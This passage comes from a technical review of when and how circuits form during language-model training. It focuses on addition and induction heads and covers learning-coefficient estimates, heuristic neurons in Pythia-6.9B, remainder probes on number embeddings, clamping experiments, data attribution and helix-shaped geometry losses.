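and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. Take a model with a single weight $w$ and its best value at zero. If the loss is $w^2$, the weight can move by $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in either direction, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the weight can move by $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the allowed range tenfold in the first case but only about threefold in the second. The second valley is flatter at the bottom and has the lower LLC. A weight that doesn't affect the loss at all adds nothing to $\lambda$.

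The LLC therefore measures complexity, since a model that needs many weights to have precise values has a high LLC. Nobody can calculate the volume directly in a real network, so researchers make many small random moves around the checkpoint, favouring moves that keep the loss low, and estimate $\lambda$ from how much the loss rises on average.

The main result comes from Hoogland and colleagues (2025). As Barez and colleagues describe it, changes in the LLC match known stages of transformer development, such as the specialisation of attention heads. The LLC can therefore divide a training run into stages even where the loss curve has no visible boundary.

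Other researchers have calculated it for one attention head at a time in a two-layer model without MLPs. Heads of the same type had similar curves during training, while the curves for different types diverged. The analysis also revealed a circuit no one had described before, which stores common sequences of tokens, including sequences with gaps. Researchers can also measure the loss on only one kind of text. On computer code, disturbing the induction heads raised the loss more than disturbing the heads that store sequences.

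For addition, researchers could estimate a layer's LLC on text made up of sums and look for training steps where it changes direction. This would narrow down which steps to examine, but it wouldn't show whether an addition circuit had formed. Estimating the LLC of single heads takes a lot of compute and has so far been done only for toy models. The theory also assumes that the model is at a local minimum of the loss, which is only approximately true of a checkpoint from the middle of training. Researchers have mostly matched changes in the LLC to events they already knew about, and according to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

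### A checklist for addition

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing any claim of sudden change with different scores, subsets and prompts, and looking for internal changes that come before the visible one. For an addition circuit, this leads to the following checks, on top of the controls already described for circuit searches and neuron paths:

1. Before looking at the curves, decide which quantity should change and how fast. Induction heads provide a benchmark, with over 75% of the final in-context learning appearing in 1 to 2% of a large model's training.
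2. Plot the logit difference and the probability of the right answer alongside accuracy. If the model writes digits separately, plot each digit too.
3. Use enough sums to measure low accuracy. To tell 0.1% from zero, a test needs several thousand.
4. Plot sums with and without carries separately, and repeat the test without worked examples in the prompt.
5. If the whole rise falls between two neighbouring checkpoints, report that interval as the longest the change could have taken.
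6. Plot the result against training tokens on both a linear and a logarithmic axis.
7. Plot every seed separately. With only one seed, describe the shape as a fact about that run.
8. Check whether the learning rate or the data changed at the same step, as Olsson and colleagues did for the learning rate.
9. Measure the internal parts during any flat stretch before the rise, and not only around the jump.
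10. Report behaviour and mechanism separately, since accuracy can jump while the circuit grows slowly.

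## When addition appears in the pretraining of language models

The most direct evidence on whether a language model learns addition suddenly or gradually comes from Pythia-6.9B, a model from 2023. In a 2024 paper, Nikankin and colleagues followed its heuristic neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern such as "the sum is between 90 and 100", through 13 checkpoints. They found that the neurons gradually developed their final roles. No one appears to have repeated the analysis on a newer model. More recent research on how models come to represent numbers suggests that these representations also develop gradually.

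### Heuristic neurons in Pythia-6.9B

The series starts at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which Nikankin and colleagues considered the model good at arithmetic, and continues every 10,000 steps to step 143,000. The checkpoints run from about 48 billion to 300 billion training tokens, 21 billion apart.

At each checkpoint, they classified neurons with the same overlap test they had used on the finished models. For example, with numbers from 0 to 300, 1,056 sums satisfy the rule that the answer is from 90 to 100. To test a neuron for this rule, they ranked all the sums by the neuron's activation, weighted by how much its output vector raised the logit of the right answer, and took the top 1,056. They counted the neuron as implementing the rule if at least 60% of these sums (634) satisfied it. For rules about a single number, they left out the weighting.

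For each neuron in the final set, they checked whether it already had the same role at earlier checkpoints. Some neurons did from the first checkpoint in the series, and the share rose gradually until the end of training. That share is an average over thousands of neurons and all four arithmetic operations, so its rise would look smooth even if each neuron had changed abruptly at a different time. The cut-off can also make a small change look like a new role, because a neuron that goes from 620 to 640 matching sums counts as new.

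Earlier checkpoints also had heuristic neurons that later lost their roles. To measure their importance, Nikankin and colleagues compared two circuits at each checkpoint, one with all its heuristic neurons and one with only those it shared with the final model. The shared neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. This share is 100% at the last checkpoint by definition, so it may have been well below 79% at the first ones.

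They also tested whether the model relied on some other mechanism early in training. At every checkpoint, they took 50 correctly answered prompts per operation and removed neurons whose rules matched each prompt. Removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero throughout training, while removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. They conclude that the heuristics were the main mechanism from early on and that a separate algorithm is unlikely.

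The ablation rules out any important route to the answer that bypasses these neurons. It is weaker evidence against an algorithm that runs through them, because many of the removed neurons write the answer, and removing those would do damage whatever computation came before. The work on Llama-3.1-8B also showed that neurons that look like separate rules can work together as circles.

The larger problem is that the series starts when the model is already good at arithmetic, so the study can't show how quickly the model learned it. Pythia has 22 published checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 22,000, and a sudden change could lie anywhere among them. The study does show that the mechanism kept developing for at least 250 billion tokens after the start of the series.

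It also provides limited evidence about addition. On prompts with numbers up to 300, the finished model got 30% of additions right, 4% of subtractions, 27% of multiplications and 75% of integer divisions. The division score overstates the model's ability, since the answer to half of the divisions is 0. Nikankin and colleagues average the growth curve over the four operations, so addition could have developed somewhat differently. They acknowledge that models that split numbers into single digits might also develop differently.

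### A late rise in OLMo-2-1B

Li and Subramani's series of ten OLMo-2-1B checkpoints comes closest to a check in a newer model, though it covers heads and whole MLPs but not neurons. They measured the share of each prompt's circuit made up of components common to nearly all prompts for the task. Across their six tasks, this share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67%. It fell mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and for addition it stayed between 7 and 19% for the rest of the main training stage.

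The model could hardly add at any point in this stage, so it probably did not form an addition circuit early and then lose it. More likely, it processed every sum in much the same way because it had not yet learned to distinguish them, so a consistent circuit does not show that a model can add.

Accuracy rose to 37% in the final stage of training, which covers only a little over 1% of the tokens. That would make the rise about as narrow as the induction window in large models. But there is no checkpoint within the stage, and the developers changed both the training data and the learning rate when it began. Li and Subramani suspect that the new data put more weight on material resembling the test tasks. The jump may therefore reflect the change in data, and the circuit behind it could have grown steadily during the stage.

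The amount of training text needed for addition also differs between the two models. Pythia-6.9B had become fairly good at arithmetic after 48 billion tokens, whereas OLMo-2-1B could barely add after 4 trillion. Model size is an obvious possible explanation, but the models were also trained on different text, and the two teams used different prompts.

### Spikes in the spectrum and separable remainders

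Heuristic neurons need information about the numbers, such as their last digits. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues studied when this information becomes available in a model's number embeddings. For the numbers 0 to 999, let $e(n)$ be the embedding of $n$ and $N = 1{,}000$. Their spectrum is

$$F(\nu) = N^{-1/2} \sum_{n<N} e^{-2\pi i n\nu}\, e(n), \qquad \Phi_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T-1} \|F(j/T)\|^2$$

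$F(\nu)$ is large if the embeddings contain a wave that repeats every $1/\nu$ numbers. $\Phi_{10}$ adds up the power of every wave that fits a whole number of times into a cycle of ten.

They also trained linear probes to predict the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$, which for $T = 10$ is the last digit. They report the result as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

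A probe that gets 55% of last digits right has a $\kappa$ of 0.45/0.9 = 50%.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the spectrum of number embeddings from every system they examined, including GPT-2, DeepSeek-V3, the recurrent model Mamba and word vectors from the 2010s. The same spikes appeared without any model when they replaced each number's embedding with how often the number occurs in the training text. This is likely because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than their neighbours. A checkpoint with a spike at period 10 may therefore have learned only how common each number is.

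### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove that spikes are necessary but not sufficient for reading off remainders. If $\Phi_{10}$ is zero, the average embedding is the same for every last digit, so a probe that relies on differences between averages can't distinguish the digits. They state that spikes are necessary for all linear probes, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the numbers 0 to 3 have the one-dimensional embeddings 0, −1, 0 and 1. The embeddings of the even and odd numbers both average zero, but the rule "above 0.5 is odd" classifies three of the four numbers correctly. The result does hold for logistic regression, the kind of probe they trained, because its best solution in this case assigns the same probabilities to every number.

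To show that a strong spike can be useless, they construct embeddings with a single dimension. For last digits, the construction is

$$e(n) = A \cdot (n \bmod 10) + B \cdot \lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

where $\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$ is the number without its last digit. Take $A = 5$. If $B = 0.03$, all the numbers ending in 6 lie between 30 and 33 and all those ending in 7 between 35 and 38, so a linear probe can separate the ten groups perfectly. If $B = 50$, then 36 lies at 180, 37 at 185 and 46 at 230. The numbers are now in their ordinary order, and their last digits run 0, 1, 2 up to 9 again and again along the line. A linear classifier can cut a line into at most ten intervals for ten classes, so it gets at most 10.9% right. Yet $\Phi_{10}$ is the same in both cases, because changing $B$ moves the averages of all ten groups by the same amount.

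In real embeddings, which have many dimensions, the question is whether there is some direction $v$ along which the groups are far apart compared with the spread inside each group:

$$\frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v}$$

$S_B$ describes the spread between the groups' averages, and $S_W$ describes the spread within the groups. The spectrum determines the total of $S_B$, which is $\Phi_T/N$, but not whether the groups differ along directions with little spread within the groups or along those with the most.

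Fu and colleagues trained several networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, including a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best separation between last digits was about a hundred times smaller.

| Model | Optimiser | κ for the last digit |
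|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Muon | 85.4% |
| Transformer | AdamW | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Muon | 77.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet | AdamW | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | Muon | 76.7% |
| Mamba-2 | AdamW | 80.1% |
| LSTM | AdamW | near 0 |
| word2vec (word vectors) | – | 29.3% |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are modern recurrent designs. Muon and AdamW are optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes in the weights. Neither optimiser was better for every architecture. An LSTM with 4 layers did no better than the one with 12, so depth did not cause the LSTM's failure. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer, raised the LSTM's $\kappa$ from chance to 39%.

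### What the training text has to contain

Next, they kept the transformer and the Muon optimiser and removed different kinds of information from the training data:

| Change to the training data | What it removes | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers can interact | Some links between numbers | 77.2% |
| No two numbers can interact | All links between numbers | 45.0% |
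| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | Distant context | 72.0% |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | All context except the previous token | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | Links between numbers and the words around them | 28.8% |
| Numbers drawn at random with their usual frequencies | Everything except frequency | near 0 |

The spectrum was almost the same in every case, but the separable remainders came from several sources at once. The words around a number carried a lot of information about it, and nearby numbers added more.

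These differences affected later learning. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, the one trained on ordinary text learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the remainders, because the model trained on random numbers also missed whatever else a model learns about numbers from text. Hong and colleagues came closer to isolating it by pushing a model's number vectors towards chosen shapes while it learned to add. Separable remainders alone gave a modest benefit, but shapes with spikes and no separable remainders gave none.

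An addition study should therefore probe for remainders at each checkpoint and not rely on the spectrum.

### Smooth growth during pretraining

Fu and colleagues tracked both measures while the transformer trained on ordinary text. The power at periods 2, 5 and 10 and the accuracy of the matching probes rose smoothly from the start, with no phase change. They contrast this with grokking in modular addition and suggest that the difference comes from the data. Numbers keep appearing in new contexts in a language model's training text, so there is no fixed set of examples to memorise first.

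The probe curve is more informative than $\Phi_T$. Because $\Phi_T$ is a sum of squares, doubling the length of every embedding would quadruple it without adding any structure. The probe curve averages over a thousand numbers, so abrupt changes in individual numbers would not be visible in it. But a sudden reorganisation of all the number embeddings into circles should have been visible, and none was.

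Not all remainders became readable in this small model. The value of $\kappa$ was 96.1% for odd and even, 63.5% for division by 5 and 34.9% for division by 4, but near zero for 3, 7 and 9. Larger, fully trained models reach higher values, with Llama-3-8B at 99.8% for division by 3 and DeepSeek-V3 at 84.4% for 7 and 92.0% for 9. Number representations seem to keep improving well beyond the 10 billion tokens of this run, but comparing different models can't show when each remainder becomes readable within one of them.

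Fu and colleagues also consider their pretrained models too small, and trained on too little text, to test on general mathematics. The smooth curves describe material that an addition circuit could use, but they do not show such a circuit forming.

### Training on addition alone

The same team also trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch only on addition, using two optimisers and two random seeds for each. In these runs, how the tokenizer split numbers made a large difference.

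The nine-digit task used numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. All the runs learned addition smoothly, and accuracy on unseen sums did not lag behind accuracy on training sums. The runs also converged on the same structure, with sharp spikes and nearly perfect probes for 2, 5 and 10.

To see why, take 36,417 + 59,808 = 96,225. The last blocks add up to 417 + 808 = 1,225, so the model has to write 225 and carry 1. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the blocks at position $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, the answer's block is

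$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

Every block is therefore a modular addition problem. Because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, circles with these periods help solve it. The models also used the same vectors for input and output numbers, so training on the task changed the embeddings directly.

In the three-digit task, each number and each answer was one token. No answer exceeded 999, so the training sums fit addition modulo 1,111 as well as ordinary addition. The results depended on the optimiser and the seed. With Muon, the spectrum had peaks at periods unrelated to the decimal system. With AdamW, one run learned the training sums and then grokked: its accuracy on unseen sums jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. The other AdamW run never learned all the training sums and stayed at chance on unseen ones. The remainder probes were near chance throughout this task, so the run that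 grokked apparently learned to add without separable decimal remainders in its embeddings.

The only sudden change in these experiments came in the setting least like ordinary pretraining. The three-digit task has only about 500,000 different sums, and the model went through them roughly 1,000 times, whereas the nine-digit task has vastly more sums. The two tasks also use different tokens, so the comparison can't establish that repetition caused the delay, but it fits findings on memorisation and grokking in smaller models.

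Other experiments confirm that the periods come from the base in which numbers are written. Models trained on six-digit sums in base 15 developed readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. Those trained in base 16 developed none. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because 10 and 15 split into factors with no common divisor greater than 1 (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), while 16 does not. This explains why base 16 offers no combination of smaller circles, but not why the model failed to separate even numbers from odd ones.

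### Three clocks

Whether addition "appears suddenly" depends on whether one tracks the representation of numbers, the mechanism that combines them, or the accuracy of the answers.

| Clock | Evidence | Earliest sign | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Remainder probes on the embeddings of a 300M transformer | Start of training | Smooth |
| Mechanism | Heuristic neurons in Pythia-6.9B | Present at the first checkpoint tested, 48 billion tokens | Gradual from there on; start unknown |
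| Accuracy | Pythia-6.9B | Good by 48 billion tokens | Unknown before that |
| Accuracy | OLMo-2-1B | Final stage, after about 4 trillion tokens | Large rise between neighbouring checkpoints |

Models probably start to represent numbers before they learn to compute with them. In OLMo-2-7B, Hong and colleagues found that the geometry of numbers was well developed long before the model could step from one number to the next. How well a model represents numbers also seems to affect its accuracy after training. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that when a model gets an addition or subtraction wrong, a probe often can't read the number from its embedding either. Making the embeddings follow the usual wave pattern more closely reduced the errors.

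A model can also store information about a number outside its embeddings. In Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in the first MLP that respond to numbers above 100, to numbers ending in 8, or to numbers near 17 or 170. Each number has its own token, so this MLP can learn to supply a last digit that no linear probe could find in the embedding. Probing only the embeddings may therefore date the representation too late, and probing again after the first MLP would help.

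The gap between mechanism and accuracy is the hardest to judge, because the study of Pythia-6.9B begins when both are already present. If heuristics accumulate one at a time, each should raise the logit of the right answer a little before the model starts getting the sum right. Nikankin and colleagues have already measured the total amount by which the matching neurons raise this logit in the fully trained Llama-3-8B. Repeating the measurement in Pythia before step 23,000, on sums the model still gets wrong, would show whether the total grows steadily before the model answers correctly or rises only when it does.

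On present evidence, I would put gradual growth well ahead for the representation and somewhat ahead for the mechanism, with accuracy still open.

### What nobody has measured

The largest gap in the evidence concerns when the connections between the circuit's parts form. In the fully trained Llama-3-8B, six attention heads are enough for addition. One copies the first number to the "=" position, another copies the second number, and a third copies the plus sign. Nikankin and colleagues did not measure when the corresponding heads form in Pythia. Heuristic neurons could accumulate slowly while the heads that supply their inputs form within a few hundred steps, or the neurons could depend on a head that forms late. Either would change how we should interpret the smooth curve.

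Studying Pythia-6.9B at more closely spaced checkpoints would take little extra work, since EleutherAI has already published them. Newer models may also be more useful for studying addition than for studying induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues ruled out OLMo for their study because its first checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably formed. Addition seems to appear later, so OLMo's checkpoints could still capture it. For their own models, Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints over the first billion tokens, spaced most closely at the start. A training run with enough arithmetic in its text could follow the same plan.

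More seeds are harder to get, because Pythia-6.9B has only one and the smaller versions with ten may not add reliably. In the three-digit experiments, changing only the seed determined whether a model grokked or never learned to add unseen numbers. A single pretraining run could also be unusual because of its seed, and its smooth curve would not show this.

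## Finding out what makes a circuit form

The number geometry that forms early in OLMo 2 7B may later enable the model to step from one number to the next, or the geometry and this ability may improve separately as the model trains on more text. A series of checkpoints can't show which is true, however closely spaced, because it doesn't include a run in which the geometry formed differently.

To separate the two explanations, researchers intervene during training and compare the result with an ordinary run. Olsson and colleagues, for example, changed the architecture so that one-layer models could form induction heads. Later experiments have changed a network's activity, its parameters, its training text or the geometry of its representations. If a circuit forms sooner after such a change, the change affects how the circuit forms, but ordinary training may still build it differently.

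### Holding activity fixed

Ablation and patching usually alter a finished model or a checkpoint. Clamping holds some of a network's activity at a chosen value throughout training while the rest of the network learns. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used clamping to find out why induction heads appear suddenly. Their two-layer networks without MLPs are now dated, but the method is still useful.

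The task was to complete prompts such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the digits stand for labels that change at random from prompt to prompt. The right answer here is 0. The network first reached a plateau where it gave the two labels in the prompt about equal probability, then quickly learned to choose the right one.

A simple calculation shows how such a plateau can arise. Suppose the answer depends on the product of three strengths, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and training minimises

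$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Training then raises $a$ at a rate of $bc(1-abc)$. If all three strengths start at 0.1, the initial rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1 instead, the initial rate is 0.9, and $a$ rises smoothly towards 1 with no plateau. Without clamping, each strength grows slowly until the others have grown, so all three rise together after a delay.

Singh and colleagues looked for parts of the induction circuit that behave like these strengths. They clamped different parts to their ideal activity and trained the rest:

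| Clamped | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer and matching | A short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
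| First layer and copying | Matching | A nearly smooth fall |
| First layer and matching | Copying | A smooth fall |

They conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the phase change. The first attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the second matches the current token to an earlier one, and the third copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers had mostly treated copying as the easy part.

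The researchers had to clamp activity because freezing weights gave inconsistent results. The second layer must learn to read the directions in which the first layer writes, and those directions depend on the random seed. When they froze first-layer weights from a finished run, learning was much faster if both runs had started from the same seed. Clamping can also slow learning, even when it supplies activity the circuit needs. Clamping one first-layer head to attend to the previous token made little difference, but clamping all eight slowed learning severely, perhaps because some of them normally help with copying.

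A clamped run measures how quickly one part can form when the others are already perfect, which never happens in an ordinary run. Singh and colleagues also took checkpoints from an ordinary run, supplied perfect matching at each one and measured the loss. The loss still fell abruptly from one checkpoint to the next, although copying had developed smoothly in the clamped run. They treat this as evidence against progress measures, which they call correlational. It is also a reason for caution about clamping, because the smooth curve may apply only when matching is already in place.

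Their last experiment connects the clamped runs to ordinary ones more convincingly. Increasing the number of character classes delayed the phase change in ordinary runs, and in the clamped runs it slowed the learning of matching but not of copying. Increasing the number of labels also delayed the ordinary phase change, but in the clamped runs it slowed copying instead. The clamped runs therefore help explain why the phase change comes later in some ordinary runs than in others, which a speed-up alone would not do.

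Researchers could try the same with addition by clamping a model's attention, from the start of training, to the pattern that brings 36 and 59 to "=". They could then put more text between the two numbers. If finding the numbers is what delays addition, the extra text should delay the ordinary model more than the clamped one.

### From thousands of weights to three numbers

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) restricted the weights instead of the activity. They trained a two-layer transformer to read $N$ pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and return that item's label. The model has one attention head per layer and keeps each layer's output in a separate part of the residual stream instead of adding it in. If each item is a vector of 64 numbers, the model has 114,688 weights.

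They proved that, under certain assumptions, 19 numbers describe all these weights at every moment of training. The first layer's weights, for example, always have the form

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{bmatrix} \alpha_1 I & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha_2 I + \alpha_3 M \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $M$ is a fixed matrix that links each label's position to its item's position. The second layer has 12 such numbers and the output layer has four.

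The proof relies on symmetry. The items are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating all of them leaves the training data statistically unchanged. The average gradient must then stay the same too. Only multiples of the identity matrix are unchanged by every rotation, and a similar argument allows $M$ for positions. Weights that start at zero already have this form, and each update preserves it.

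In the experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large. One ($\alpha_3$) makes each label attend to the item before it, another ($\beta_2$) makes the final item attend to the matching label, and the third ($\gamma_3$) outputs that label. These three correspond closely to Singh and colleagues' subcircuits. When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner.

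This is better evidence about how the circuit forms in ordinary training than a large speed-up would be, because the same three numbers grow in the unrestricted run, and removing everything else hardly changes how they grow. However, the ordinary training here is that of a toy model.

For this three-number model, they also proved the order in which the numbers grow. The output number grows first, after a time proportional to $N$. The number for matching grows next, and the number for attention to the preceding item grows last, both after times proportional to $N^2$. An untrained attention head averages everything in the prompt, and this average contains a little of the right label, so the output layer can start learning immediately. The plateau in Singh and colleagues' network, where both labels get equal probability, looks like this first stage.

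Two results from language models do not fit the theory well. In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues found that features for the preceding token formed before most induction features, whereas in the theory, attention to the preceding item forms last. Knowing the previous token helps with many predictions in ordinary text, but in the toy task it is not useful on its own.

The effect of context length differs too. In the theory, doubling the number of pairs eventually quadruples the training time. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for language models, converted from tokens to training steps, makes the number of steps proportional to $C^{-0.62}$, where $C$ is the context length, so doubling the context should cut the steps by about a third. One likely reason for the difference is that a language model learns from every token in its context, while the toy model learns only from the last one.

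The proof also assumes that the weights start at exactly zero and that gradients are averaged over all possible data. The result about timing assumes that the vectors are all perpendicular and that the question always concerns the last pair. In Muşat and colleagues' experiments, a standard two-layer transformer ended up with a similar weight structure. To test whether it also gets there by the same route, one could restrict its weights in the same way, start them at random values, and check whether the order and timing still hold.

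### Tracing a head to its training text

A circuit also depends on the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) estimated how much each sample of training text contributes to a particular attention head. It used influence functions, which predict how a measurement would change if training gave one sample slightly more weight.

Let $f$ measure how strongly a head promotes the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, tested on repeated random sequences. If $L(z)$ is the model's loss on training sample $z$, the influence of that sample is

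$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

All the gradients are with respect to the head's own weights. $H$ is the Hessian, which describes how quickly the slope of the total loss changes as these weights change. Adding $\epsilon L(z)$ to the total loss, for a small $\epsilon$, shifts the best values of these weights by $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Multiplying this shift by $\nabla f$ gives the change in the head's behaviour.

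Suppose the head had a single weight, with $\nabla L(z) = -2$, $H = 4$ and $\nabla f = 3$. The weight would move by $0.5\epsilon$ and $f$ would rise by $1.5\epsilon$, so the influence is 1.5.

The full Hessian is too large to invert, so Chen and colleagues used an approximation. The formula also assumes the model is at a minimum of its loss, which is not true in the middle of training. They therefore checked the estimates by retraining Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when the heads form. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened induction heads. Repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect.

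Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database rows and strings like "AczgAczgAczg", which makes sense for heads that copy earlier text. Deleting samples gives better evidence about ordinary training than repeating them, because the deleted samples were part of it. But the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the samples were deleted or repeated, so these samples affect when the heads form, and other text can also produce them.

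The influential samples were also spread evenly over the steps that Chen and colleagues analysed and did not cluster when the heads formed. To test whether timing mattered, they replaced the influential samples at steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later steps. These also worked better than random replacements. In another test, they ignored a random 95% of the samples in the window, and the induction score still rose.

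Chen and colleagues interpret this as steady accumulation, in which every stretch of text contributes, the change happens once the model has seen enough tokens, and influential samples make it happen sooner. The tests do make it unlikely that a few special documents trigger the change. Steady accumulation also fits the calculation with three strengths, in which a constant supply of similar data produces a sudden drop in the loss.

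The idea that a circuit needs a fixed number of tokens to form is less convincing. Masking 95% of the samples removes most of the tokens but none of the training steps, and the remaining 5% may still push the weights in roughly the right direction. In Aoyama and colleagues' formula, smaller batches need fewer tokens before the rise begins. Masking different shares of the samples could show whether the delay depends on the number of remaining tokens or the number of steps.

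Deleting the influential samples also weakened in-context learning, and repeating them improved it. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, though they acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders. Repetitive text might improve induction heads and in-context learning separately. Researchers could use clamping to help test this, by repeating the same text while preventing induction heads from forming. Any remaining improvement in in-context learning would have to come from something other than induction heads.

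The influence scores have a similar limit, because they cover only text that acts directly on a head's weights. They miss text that first strengthens an earlier head that this one depends on. An addition neuron depends on the attention heads that bring it the two numbers, so its scores could miss much of the text that made it possible.

### How the data can change the route

Chen and colleagues' interventions mostly changed when a circuit formed. Changing the data can also alter the stages a model passes through. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, using questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?"

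When asked to compare two countries by area, a model can choose the one it has read about more often, always choose the first or last one mentioned, or actually compare their areas. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers fitted a regression at each checkpoint that predicted the model's choices from the countries' frequencies, positions and true areas. They then removed one predictor at a time. For example, if its predictions got much worse without frequency, the model was probably relying on frequency.

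They trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with sentences that state the right comparison. The total amount of data stayed the same, but the share of comparison sentences varied. The models always began by preferring the more frequent country. This preference peaked at step 200 and faded by about step 1,000, and what followed depended on the mixture:

| Share of comparison sentences | After the frequency phase |
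|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | A lasting preference for one position; the model never learns the task |
| 0.1% | A shorter position phase, then increasing use of the true areas from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Use of the true areas within the first 1,000 steps, with no position phase |

The model trained on the 1% mixture learned fastest and skipped the position phase, which the slower model went through. Someone who studied only the faster model would have missed that phase. This matters for addition because small models usually see far more sums than a language model does.

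Chan and colleagues also changed how often the text mentioned each country. Natural text mentions a few countries very often and most others rarely. When they made the frequencies roughly equal, the frequency phase weakened and the model learned the task sooner. They acknowledge that this comparison is less well controlled than the first, because they had to choose different passages, which also changed the topics.

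In the larger OLMo-2 models, which were trained without added comparison sentences, the phases mostly appeared in the same order. When comparing country areas, the 1B and 7B models never got past the position phase. The 13B model began to use the true areas after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32B model after about 400 billion. To check the missing early period, Chan and colleagues retrained the 1B model for its first 1,000 steps. Frequency became the main predictor within 200 steps for most of the nine comparison tasks.

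The agreement makes it more plausible that the small models follow a natural route, at least with 0.1% comparison sentences. But the evidence from OLMo is observational, and the regressions describe the models' answers without identifying a circuit. An intervention at scale could repeat OLMo-2-1B's final training stage, when its addition improved sharply, with no arithmetic data and with different amounts of it. This would show how much of the improvement comes from the new data.

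### Pulling numbers onto a helix

The most direct intervention on addition comes from Hong and colleagues, who gave models a ready-made geometry for numbers while they were learning to add. At each chosen layer $\ell$, they compared the model's vectors for the numbers, $H_\ell$, with ideal positions on a helix, $F$. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\ell \in S}\big(1 - \mathrm{CKA}(H_\ell, F)\big), \qquad \mathrm{CKA}(H,F) = \frac{\langle K_H, K_F\rangle}{\|K_H\|\,\|K_F\|}$$

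$S$ is the set of layers. $K_H$ contains the inner products between every pair of number vectors, after subtracting the average vector from each, and $K_F$ contains the corresponding inner products for the helix. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) therefore compares how the numbers relate to one another, regardless of how the arrangement is rotated or scaled.

For example, suppose the target places 0, 1 and 2 at equal distances along a line. A model that places them in that order, or in reverse, has a CKA of 1 and no extra loss. If it places them in the order 0, 2, 1, its CKA is 0.25 and its extra loss is 0.75.

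The target is Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix with an extra circle of period 1,000. Training minimises the usual language-modelling loss plus $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}$, with $\lambda = 5$ in the main experiments. The extra term applies only between 5% and 40% of the way through training.

In models with 53 million parameters, the helix raised accuracy on unseen sums from 18.4% to 69.9%. These figures are averages over the whole of training and over eight seeds, using the best learning rate for each method, so they reflect both how early a model learns and how accurate it becomes. With four times as much training, the gap narrowed to 16.4 points (68.7% without the helix and 85.1% with it), and every model without the helix also reached 90% accuracy at some point. The helix therefore speeds up learning that can also happen in ordinary training.

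As a control, Hong and colleagues assigned the same helix positions to the wrong numbers. In a comparison at a single learning rate, the correct helix raised average accuracy by 62.0 points, and the shuffled one lowered it by 1.8. When sums made up 7% of the tokens instead of 2%, the shuffled helix lowered average accuracy by 23.6 points. The gain therefore depends on giving each number the right position and doesn't come just from adding an extra loss term.

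The timing mattered as well. In one set of runs, the extra loss acted on numbers in web text and always stopped at 40% of training:

| Extra loss starts at | Tokens needed to reach 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| The first step | 126 million |
| 5% or 10% of training | 86 million |
| 20% of training | 112 million |

Hong and colleagues suggest that the extra loss adds little before the model has formed any representation of numbers. But starting it later also shortens the time the model trains with it, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the starting time.

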